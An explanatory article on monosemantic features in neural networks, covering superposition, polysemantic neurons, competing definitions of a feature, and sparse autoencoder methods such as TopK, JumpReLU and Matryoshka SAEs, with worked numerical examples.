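# Monosemantic features in neural networks: meaning, measurement, coverage and the limits for safety

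## What is a feature, and why might one neuron carry several?

A monosemantic feature is a part of a neural network that responds to only one concept, such as mentions of one particular bridge or edges that curve in one direction. Researchers want such features because a trained network comes with no explanation of how it works. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody decides what any single number is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out after training. Researchers in the field often compare the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison goes back at least to a 2021 paper quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). They hope that being able to read a network will let people explain its harmful behaviour and perhaps predict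 some of it.

### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers, each containing many neurons. Each neuron outputs a single number, called its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function. One common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, while the activations change with every input. The activations of one layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

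Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or bits of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neurons" in the usual sense, to mean the hidden units of these MLPs. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). An activation of 3 therefore pushes the stream three times as far as an activation of 1, and the push is always along the same line. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the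 next token.

### Why researchers want parts

All of these numbers can be inspected, but they have too many possible combinations to search. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studies about the smallest language model that raises this problem, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, the layer would have 2⁵¹² possible states, a number with 155 digits, and real activations vary continuously. The space also grows exponentially with the size of the model. Bricken and colleagues see no way around this unless the space splits into independent components that a person can understand one at a time. With 512 such components, a person would have 512 descriptions to write, which is feasible.

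Neurons are the obvious place to look for features, and some do represent just one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. They found a family of neurons that each fire for curves at one orientation, and could see from the weights how the network builds a curve from smaller curves and lines. A neuron in a later layer fires for dog heads at any angle.

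Other neurons respond to several different things. One of them, numbered 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues thought it was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, because the images they generated to excite it as strongly as possible showed distinct whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. However, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata now argues that the field misread its standard examples. The usual example from language comes from Bricken and colleagues, who found that a single neuron in their small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

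Researchers call a neuron that carries several features polysemantic. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to both cats and cars, so its activation alone does not show which one is in the picture. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that researchers cannot consider individually.

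### Features as directions

Researchers use the word "feature" for the right unit of analysis, since the neuron is sometimes the wrong one. The term is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features. It could be any property that humans understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may well detect a chemical regularity that no human has named yet. They tentatively settle on a third definition, which they admit is slightly circular: a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

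A single neuron corresponds to one axis of the activation space, but a feature can also lie along other directions. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Some direction in that space seems to represent gender, and it need not line up with any one coordinate.

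The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like this. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give, networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces. Written out, an activation vector **x** is a weighted sum

**x** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + *a*₃**d**₃ + …

where each **d** is the fixed direction of one feature and each *a* says how strongly that feature is present. The property itself may be as complicated as sarcasm. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activation vector, has to be this simple. There is a decent reason to expect it, too. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of what it receives, so it can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a network that stored its features in some more tangled format would need extra layers to get them back.

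In an MLP layer, there is some pressure for features to line up with neurons, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. The residual stream has no such function. If the whole stream were rotated, and the weights that read from it and write to it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to be meaningful, and a researcher who studies it has to find the feature directions some other way.

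### Three features in two dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost at right angles.

Three features, A, B and C, can be represented in a plane by three arrows of length 1 from the origin, each 120 degrees from the next. Adding up the arrows for a set of features gives a point that stores the set. The reading for each feature is the dot product of that point with the feature's arrow, which measures how far the point lies along the arrow. Any two of the arrows have a dot product of −0.5, so each stored feature adds −0.5 to the readings of the other two. A ReLU then sets any negative readings to zero.

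| Features present | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, with B at half strength | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, it is recovered exactly, so two dimensions can hold three features without error. When A and B are both present and equally strong, the ReLU output correctly shows those two, but each at half its true strength. If B is weaker than A, it can disappear from the output. When all three are present and equally strong, their arrows cancel, and the output is the same as for an empty input.

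The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three is present half the time, independently of the others. Then 57% of the inputs that contain any of the features contain two or more, and the readings are wrong more often than not. If each is present one time in a hundred, that share falls to 1%. Features that are absent from most inputs are called sparse, and real concepts do seem to be sparse. For example, most words in most texts have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are good candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

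The same drawing shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. Let the horizontal and vertical coordinates be the outputs of two neurons, allowing negative values, and let A point along the horizontal axis. The horizontal neuron's output is then non-zero for all three features, and the vertical neuron's is non-zero for both B and C. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would see each respond to several features, even though each of the three directions has exactly one meaning.

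### What small networks do when trained

The geometry allows such an arrangement, and Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds it. They generated artificial inputs, lists of numbers in which each number stands for a feature and is zero when that feature is absent. They then trained a very small network to compress each list into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. The features differed in importance, meaning how much an error on them counted. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, meaning that no feature was ever absent, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is the triangle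 above.

The ReLU is essential. Elhage and colleagues show that without it, the training error is roughly the sum of two terms, one for each feature the network fails to represent and one for each overlap between two features, which grows with the square of their dot product. If the three features are equally important, representing two at right angles and dropping the third gives an error of 1. The triangle represents all three, but each feature leaks into the two others, and these six overlaps add 0.25 each, for an error of 1.5. Shortening the arrows reduces this to 1 at best, so a purely linear network gains nothing from superposition. With a ReLU, and only one feature present at a time, the triangle's error falls to zero, because all six leaks are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero.

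In tighter packings, a ReLU alone does not remove all the interference between features. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so each feature produces a positive reading of about 0.31 for its neighbours, which the ReLU lets through. In the trained networks, a negative bias subtracts a little from every reading before the ReLU, and somewhat longer arrows make up for the loss.

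In a space of *n* dimensions, the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with *n*. A layer with thousands of dimensions could therefore in principle hold far more features than it has neurons, with each feature interfering only slightly with the others. If large models do this, even a complete description of their neurons would describe the wrong units, and researchers would have to find the feature directions another way, such as by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to recover them.

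### Other routes to a polysemantic neuron

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model that has a single neuron, which can only be on or off. Four features occur equally often and never together, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the example involves no superposition. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once,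 but they gave up on the approach when the neurons stayed polysemantic anyway.

A neuron may also come to carry several features by accident. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights, among other factors, push several features onto one neuron early in training, and further training then reinforces the overlap. This can happen even when the network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

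Superposition is still a hypothesis about real networks. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks on synthetic data, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Cammarata, who helped introduce the idea in 2020, now thinks it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

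## What does it mean to call a neuron or feature monosemantic?

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "polysemanticity" for the observation that a neuron responds to several features, and "superposition" for one hypothesis about the cause. It separates the two terms because researchers observe polysemantic neurons whether or not superposition produces them. Even the observation requires judgement, because someone has to decide that cats and cars are two features and that curves at one orientation are one.

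### From "multifaceted" to "monosemantic"

Image researchers noticed early that one neuron can respond to pictures that look nothing alike. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied a classifier with 1,000 output neurons, one for each category, such as "grocery store". The usual way to see what a neuron detects was to start from a random image and adjust its pixels until the neuron fired strongly, but this often produced a jumble of parts. They instead sorted the roughly 1,300 training images of a category into ten clusters and started each run from the average of the images nearest one cluster's centre. For the grocery store neuron, this produced separate pictures of rows of produce and of a shopfront. They called such neurons multifaceted and found them at every level of the network.

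Four years later, Olah and colleagues defined "polysemantic" in the glossary of *Zoom In* as a special case of "multifaceted". A multifaceted unit responds to several different cases, and a polysemantic one responds to several *unrelated* cases. Their dog-head detector combines a pathway for heads facing left with another for heads facing right, so it is multifaceted but not polysemantic, because the two cases are related. The opposite of polysemantic was then "pure". By September 2022, Elhage and colleagues were using "monosemantic" in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and two months later *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) had a form of the word in its title. Neuroscientists have an older name for much the same idea, the "grandmother cell", and *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) makes the comparison.

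Under the usual working definition, given in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, where a feature is a property of the input that most people would recognise. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) gives a stricter definition, in which neurons and features correspond one to one. Ten neurons that each activate only for French text would all meet the first definition but not the second, because they share a feature.

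The definition depends on what counts as "unrelated". In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped several features together.

### How broad is one concept?

A neuron that fires for cars seems to have one meaning. So does a neuron that fires only for red cars at night, although its meaning combines three others. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts.

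The problem also turns up in experiments. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that track more than 100 features in seven language models, by training simple classifiers that could read only a few neurons, or just one. Suppose that a neuron fires on all the French text in a test set, but that half of the text on which it fires is not French. It could be polysemantic, with French as one of several unrelated meanings, or it could have a single broader meaning, such as Romance languages. If it fires only on French but misses much of it, it may be a detector of French nouns. (Later work scores these two kinds of error separately, as specificity and sensitivity.)

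The choice of test data can hide the difference. If a researcher looking for a "politician" neuron compares politicians' names with random words, a neuron for people in general will pass the test, because few random words refer to people. If the data contains only names, a neuron for anything political will also pass.

Whether a neuron is monosemantic therefore depends on which list of concepts the researcher starts from. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* avoids this problem by using purpose-built tasks whose useful features are known, but nobody has a list of the useful features for a real language model.

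### What would count as a feature?

The three definitions of "feature" in *Toy Models of Superposition* give different answers for the same cases.

| Candidate | Any function of the input | A property that people understand | A property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | Yes | Yes | Yes, if large networks do so |
| Red car at night | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
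| Cat or car | Yes | No, people see two | No, if large networks separate the two |
| A chemical regularity that nobody has named | Yes | No | Yes, if large networks do so |

If any function of the input counts as a feature, every neuron is monosemantic, because whatever it computes is one function. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a function of the input, which is why Olah and colleagues could write of a "polysemantic feature". On the other two definitions, that phrase is close to a contradiction. Defining features by human understanding makes "monosemantic" a meaningful label, but whether a neuron is monosemantic then depends partly on people. Defining them by larger networks, which Elhage and colleagues prefer for now, avoids this problem, but the answer then depends on networks that may not exist. This definition also assumes that a large enough network will separate its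 concepts.

### Why training can favour two meanings

That assumption is not obviously safe, as the single-neuron model of Bricken and colleagues shows. With four concepts that never occur together, firing for two of them gave a lower loss (ln 2, about 0.69) than firing for one (¾ ln 3, about 0.82). The loss on each input is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With *n* such concepts, all equally common, and a neuron that fires for *k* of them, the average loss is

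[*k* ln *k* + (*n* − *k*) ln(*n* − *k*)] / *n*

which is lowest when *k* is half of *n*. The pull towards mixed meanings therefore grows with the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, a neuron that fires for just one reduces the loss from 4.61 to 4.55, while a neuron that fires for fifty reduces it to 3.91. A neuron that is on half the time simply conveys more information than one that is nearly always off.

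The result depends on the loss function. Bricken and colleagues note that a model trained on squared error may do equally well whether a neuron fires for one concept or for two, and with four concepts it does. When a model spreads its probability evenly over *m* tokens, the squared error is 1 − 1/*m*. Firing for one concept then gives an average error of ¾ × ⅔ = ½, and firing for two gives 1 − ½ = ½. Language models train on the logarithmic loss, so they doubt that any change of architecture could make one fully monosemantic. They trained their sparse autoencoder on squared error, which does not have this particular bias.

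Adding neurons can ease the shortage in the example. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, the experiments in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* showed that using more neurons per layer reduced polysemanticity but required more computation. The survey also reports mixed evidence on how monosemanticity relates to performance. One group improved a model by reducing monosemanticity, while another found that monosemanticity and model capacity increase together.

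Neurons can also look polysemantic because the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose one feature raises the activation of two neurons, while another raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which Neel Nanda writes that superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity, but not the other way round.

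### Inputs, effects and weak activations

People usually describe a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bricken and colleagues say a person should also be able to describe what happens in later layers when the unit's value changes, and that the two descriptions should agree. Curve detectors in InceptionV1 do well by this standard, since the later neurons that use them detect circles, spirals and other things made of curves.

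The two kinds of evidence can also disagree. Smith used features from small language models to study how the models handle relative clauses, and several features seemed to mark whether a noun was singular or plural. But across the whole dataset, the inputs that most strongly activated many of these features suggested a narrower meaning. Smith concludes, paraphrasing Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere. This conflicts with *Toy Models of Superposition*. For Elhage and colleagues, the most important property of a good decomposition is that each feature's meaning does not depend on the values of the others.

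Weak activations also make it hard to establish that a neuron is monosemantic. Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that curve detectors detect curves, but still could not rule out other triggers that are rare or excite the neurons only slightly. Some weak activations may just be interference between overlapping features, but *Softmax Linear Units* suggests that a network can also use them. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with one that lets the strongest neurons in a layer suppress the others, so that the values 4, 1, 4, 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2, 0. In blinded tests, people could then quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, although the gain was smaller in the largest model.

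Some of that gain may be misleading. A feature with a value of 1 in each of four neurons shrinks to a quarter in each, but a later rescaling step can restore it. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that the new function makes some features clearer while hiding others in small activations. Anyone who looked only at large activations might well call these neurons monosemantic.

If a single stray activation disqualifies a neuron, very few neurons will qualify, and nobody can check all possible inputs. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem dedicated to French text or Python code, but wrote that conclusive statements about monosemanticity "remain methodologically out of reach". In practice, researchers treat monosemanticity as a matter of degree. Bricken and colleagues claim only that their features are *more* monosemantic than neurons, and Smith, despite doubts about simple concepts,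 accepts such comparisons. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores monosemanticity numerically. The method converts a neuron's example inputs into vectors, sorts them into two clusters and measures how much the clusters differ in direction. The grocery store neuron's score would then depend on how much the vectors for produce differ in direction from those for shopfronts.

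### Interpretable, indivisible, important

People often use "monosemantic" as if it implied three other properties, but it can come apart from each of them.

A monosemantic unit need not be interpretable. A network might have a unit for one chemical regularity that no chemist recognises, and *Softmax Linear Units* allows for such "alien features". (The working definition excludes them, since it counts only properties that most people would recognise.) Conversely, a polysemantic unit can be fairly easy to describe, as with the textbook example, neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars.

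A unit with a single meaning can also be a combination of simpler features. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A researcher who extracts too many features might get nine instead, one for each combination. The unit for red squares would fire only for red squares, so it would pass any test of single meaning, even though the model represents them with separate features for "red" and "square". Researchers have since found that larger dictionaries often split features in this way.

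*Causal importance* is also separate from monosemanticity. Setting all of a French neuron's outgoing weights to zero would leave it firing only for French, but deleting it would then change nothing. In the single-neuron model above, the neuron fires for two concepts, so it is not monosemantic, yet all of the model's accuracy above chance depends on it.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the interest in monosemantic features comes from the hope of listing them all. Smith calls the view behind this hope the strong feature hypothesis and breaks it into separate claims. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which Smith thought well supported in 2024, is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions. The strong form is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. The strong feature hypothesis also assumes monosemanticity, meaning that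 each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. If the strong form and this assumption are both true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. Few researchers had defended the strong feature hypothesis outright. Bricken and colleagues, for example, took no position on whether models are actually composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Smith objected that plans to list every feature and check whether each is safe make sense only if the hypothesis is true.

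One objection is that a dictionary of features can grow without explaining more. At the extreme, it could have one entry for every piece of training data. Smith compares this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and cannot see why that is the opposite of a number system.

Some parts of a computation have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had such a variable, the texts that activate it would probably seem unrelated, even if the variable were stored as a single direction. Smith had not found one in a language model, and argued only that it would be surprising if none existed.

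The most far-reaching objection is that a system can act on something without representing it anywhere. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates it with AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If AlphaZero prefers a move because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no internal variable that represents the reason. The example is weaker evidence about language models than it looks, because AlphaZero's search runs in ordinary code outside the network. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and uses AlphaZero only to show that such tacit knowledge is possible.

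Readers of the essay mostly agreed with it, but several asked Smith how to test the hypothesis. One pointed out that current methods cannot distinguish a network whose features are not directions from one whose features are directions that people fail to understand. Smith replied that a mechanism that has a clear function but does not break down into single directions would count against the strong form, and cited work on features that need more than one dimension. Smith conceded that supporters could still rescue the hypothesis by loosening the definition of "feature", though it would then predict much less. The same reader also reported, from work with collaborators, that many concepts were hard to steer (to turn up or down by adding a direction to the activations), and took this to suggest that models do not represent those concepts linearly. That would be weak evidence against the strong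 form.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", and that the view had become much less common. The review's main argument is that the view leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the feature becomes active in the right places. A defender could answer that simpler features explain this, and that still simpler ones explain those, down to the tokens, but that answer relies on the connections between features as well as the catalogue. Smith's example is a feature for Arabic, which might only check for letters of the Arabic alphabet or might also be sensitive to grammar. The second would be far harder to explain, even though both could appear in the catalogue as "Arabic".

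## How are features extracted from a trained network?

A trained network's features are not labelled, so researchers have to infer their directions from the network's activations. This is a form of dictionary learning, which takes many vectors and finds a large set of directions such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of only a few of them. Most interpretability researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple second network trained on the activations of the first. The SAE learns directions without being given a list of concepts, and people or language models then work out what each direction responds to.

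### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

Researchers first run the model on a large body of text and record the activation vector for each token at one chosen place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. They then shuffle these vectors and rescale them all by one constant, so that the training settings have roughly the same effect across models.

The SAE takes one activation vector **x** at a time. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each of its *m* features:

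*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

Here *f*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, **e**ᵢ is the encoder's direction for that feature, and *b*ᵢ is a bias added before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. There are usually many more features than **x** has dimensions.

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the vector from these strengths:

**x̂** = **c** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ

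The result **x̂** is the reconstruction, **c** is a constant vector, and **d**ᵢ is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of feature *i* in the model's activation space. The **d** vectors together are the dictionary. Training adjusts **e**, *b*, **d** and **c** to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths (their L1 norm) multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses.

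Suppose that training has found the three arrows at 120 degrees in the plane, so that **e** and **d** both equal the arrow for each feature, and that all biases are zero. The encoder then gives the same readings as in the earlier example, and when only A is present, the decoder rebuilds **x** exactly. If B is also present at half strength, **x** is (0.75, 0.43), but the encoder gives strengths of 0.75, 0 and 0. B is therefore missing from the description, and the reconstruction is (0.75, 0), with a squared error of about 0.19.

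A better answer exists, since A plus half of B gives **x** exactly, but the encoder has only one step to find it. Finding the best sparse answer is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for large problems. Bricken and colleagues tried several iterative methods that search more thoroughly than an SAE, but they chose the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at picking features out of superposition.

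Without the penalty, an SAE with more features than dimensions could reconstruct its inputs in endless ways, most of them meaningless. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, shows the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error for SAEs with 131,072 features on the MLP of a one-layer model. With λ at 2, about 100 features were active per token and the normalised squared error was 0.03. Raising λ to 10 cut the active features to 20 but increased the error to 0.13. The notes give no rule for setting λ beyond using the value that produces the most useful features.

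If the decoder vectors could have any length, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every *f* and doubling every **d**. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the lengths at 1. Anthropic later let the lengths vary but multiplied each *f* in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, and considered this the most important improvement to its training method.

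Neither term of the loss depends on how later layers use the activation. Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature's effects on the output can therefore serve as an independent check on its meaning. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the drawback is that an imperfect reconstruction may leave out the features that matter most for behaviour.

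### Why the penalty shrinks activations

Suppose that an activation contains one feature at a true strength of 2, along a direction that the SAE has learned perfectly. If the SAE gives it strength *f* and λ is 0.4, the loss is

(2 − *f*)² + 0.4*f*

The slope of this expression is −2(2 − *f*) + 0.4, which is zero at *f* = 1.8. The loss there is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, lower than the 0.80 at the correct value, *f* = 2. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards a strength that is 10% too low, even though its direction is exactly right.

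The same calculation for a true strength *g* gives *f* = *g* − λ/2, so every feature loses the same amount. A feature with strength 0.5 drops to 0.3, and one with strength 0.15 drops to zero. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same result, except that the loss is also multiplied by *d* because the error is averaged over *d* dimensions. Researchers call the effect shrinkage or feature suppression.

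Penalising the number of active features (their L0 norm) would avoid this shrinkage. If an active feature adds a flat 0.4 to the loss regardless of its strength, then *f* = 2 gives a loss of 0.4, *f* = 1.8 gives 0.44, and *f* = 0 gives 4, so the loss is lowest at the correct value. Weak features still disappear, in this case those below about 0.63, but the rest keep their full strength. However, the count doesn't change when the weights move slightly, so it provides no gradient for training, and the L1 penalty was used as a convenient substitute.

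### TopK, JumpReLU and other ways to select features

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen variants of the basic design. Several try to reduce shrinkage by separately estimating which features are active and how strong they are, which a ReLU does in one step. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. Two later designs, TopK and JumpReLU, do it more simply.

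In a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps the *k* largest readings for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is just the squared error, so no penalty shrinks the readings. The researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of trying different values of λ to reach it. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active features, and that the gap grew with the size of the dictionary.

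A fixed *k* gives every token the same number of features, regardless of how many it needs. BatchTopK instead keeps the *B* × *k* largest feature activations across a batch of *B* tokens, so some tokens get more than *k* features and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, because otherwise a token's features would depend on which other tokens were in its batch.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, leaving readings above it unchanged and setting those below it to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains the advantage with a feature whose reading is high when the concept is present, and low but sometimes positive when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias enough to remove them also reduces every true positive by the same amount. The table shows what each method does to the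 readings of four features on one token.

| Method | Resulting activations |
|---|---|
| Readings before selection | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, −0.4 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 |
| ReLU with every bias lowered by 0.5 | 1.5, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| TopK with *k* = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds 0.5, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5 | 2.0, 0, 0.3, 0 |

JumpReLU SAEs are trained to minimize squared error plus λ times the number of active features. On almost any single activation, moving a feature's threshold slightly leaves this loss unchanged, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The average loss over many activations does change, because a few readings always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that change from the readings in a narrow window around the threshold. If dropping the feature on those readings would add more error than the penalty it saves, the threshold should go down, and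 otherwise up.

One comparison of JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs used dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. Both produced more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These features tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary.

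### Keeping the general features

Better selection does not fix another side effect of sparsity, which is that the penalty can favor merging features. Suppose a model represents "female" and "Lily" as two directions at right angles, and both are present at strength 1 whenever the name Lily appears. An SAE with one feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ on that token. If it instead learns one combined feature halfway between them, with strength √2, and keeps its "female" feature off for this name, the reconstruction is just as good and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. If the penalty counts active features, it falls by half.

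Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) observed this case in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words in general, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate feature fired on that name instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. It makes the general feature unreliable, and someone who read only its description would not know about the exceptions.

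A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, changes the loss. The researcher picks several sizes, *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … < *m*ₙ, and requires a good reconstruction at each of them:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**(*m*₁)‖² + ‖**x** − **x̂**(*m*₂)‖² + … + ‖**x** − **x̂**(*m*ₙ)‖²

where **x̂**(*m*) uses only the first *m* features. (There is also a small extra term to prevent dead features.) The smallest dictionary has no room for a "Lily" feature, so a "female" feature that switched off for Lily would leave an error there. General features therefore tend to come early and stay whole, while later ones can specialise.

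This method works with the selection rules above, and Bussmann and colleagues combined it with BatchTopK for their tests on Gemma 2 2B. It considerably reduced both absorption and the merging of independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into one feature. Reconstruction was slightly worse, as expected when the early features have to work without the later ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same advantages but notes that the method does not remove these problems entirely.

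### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues carried out the first of two landmark SAE studies at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues developed the approach independently at about the same time. Bricken's team collected 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer model and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. Most of their detailed analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. Training on more data made the features look considerably sharper and easier to interpret.

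During training, some features stopped activating on any input. If a feature's input to the ReLU is always negative, it gets no gradient, so ordinary training cannot reactivate it. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for such features and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute. For the largest SAE, they used trends from smaller runs to choose how long to train. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. One feature responded to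 mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead at the end of training | Alive, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

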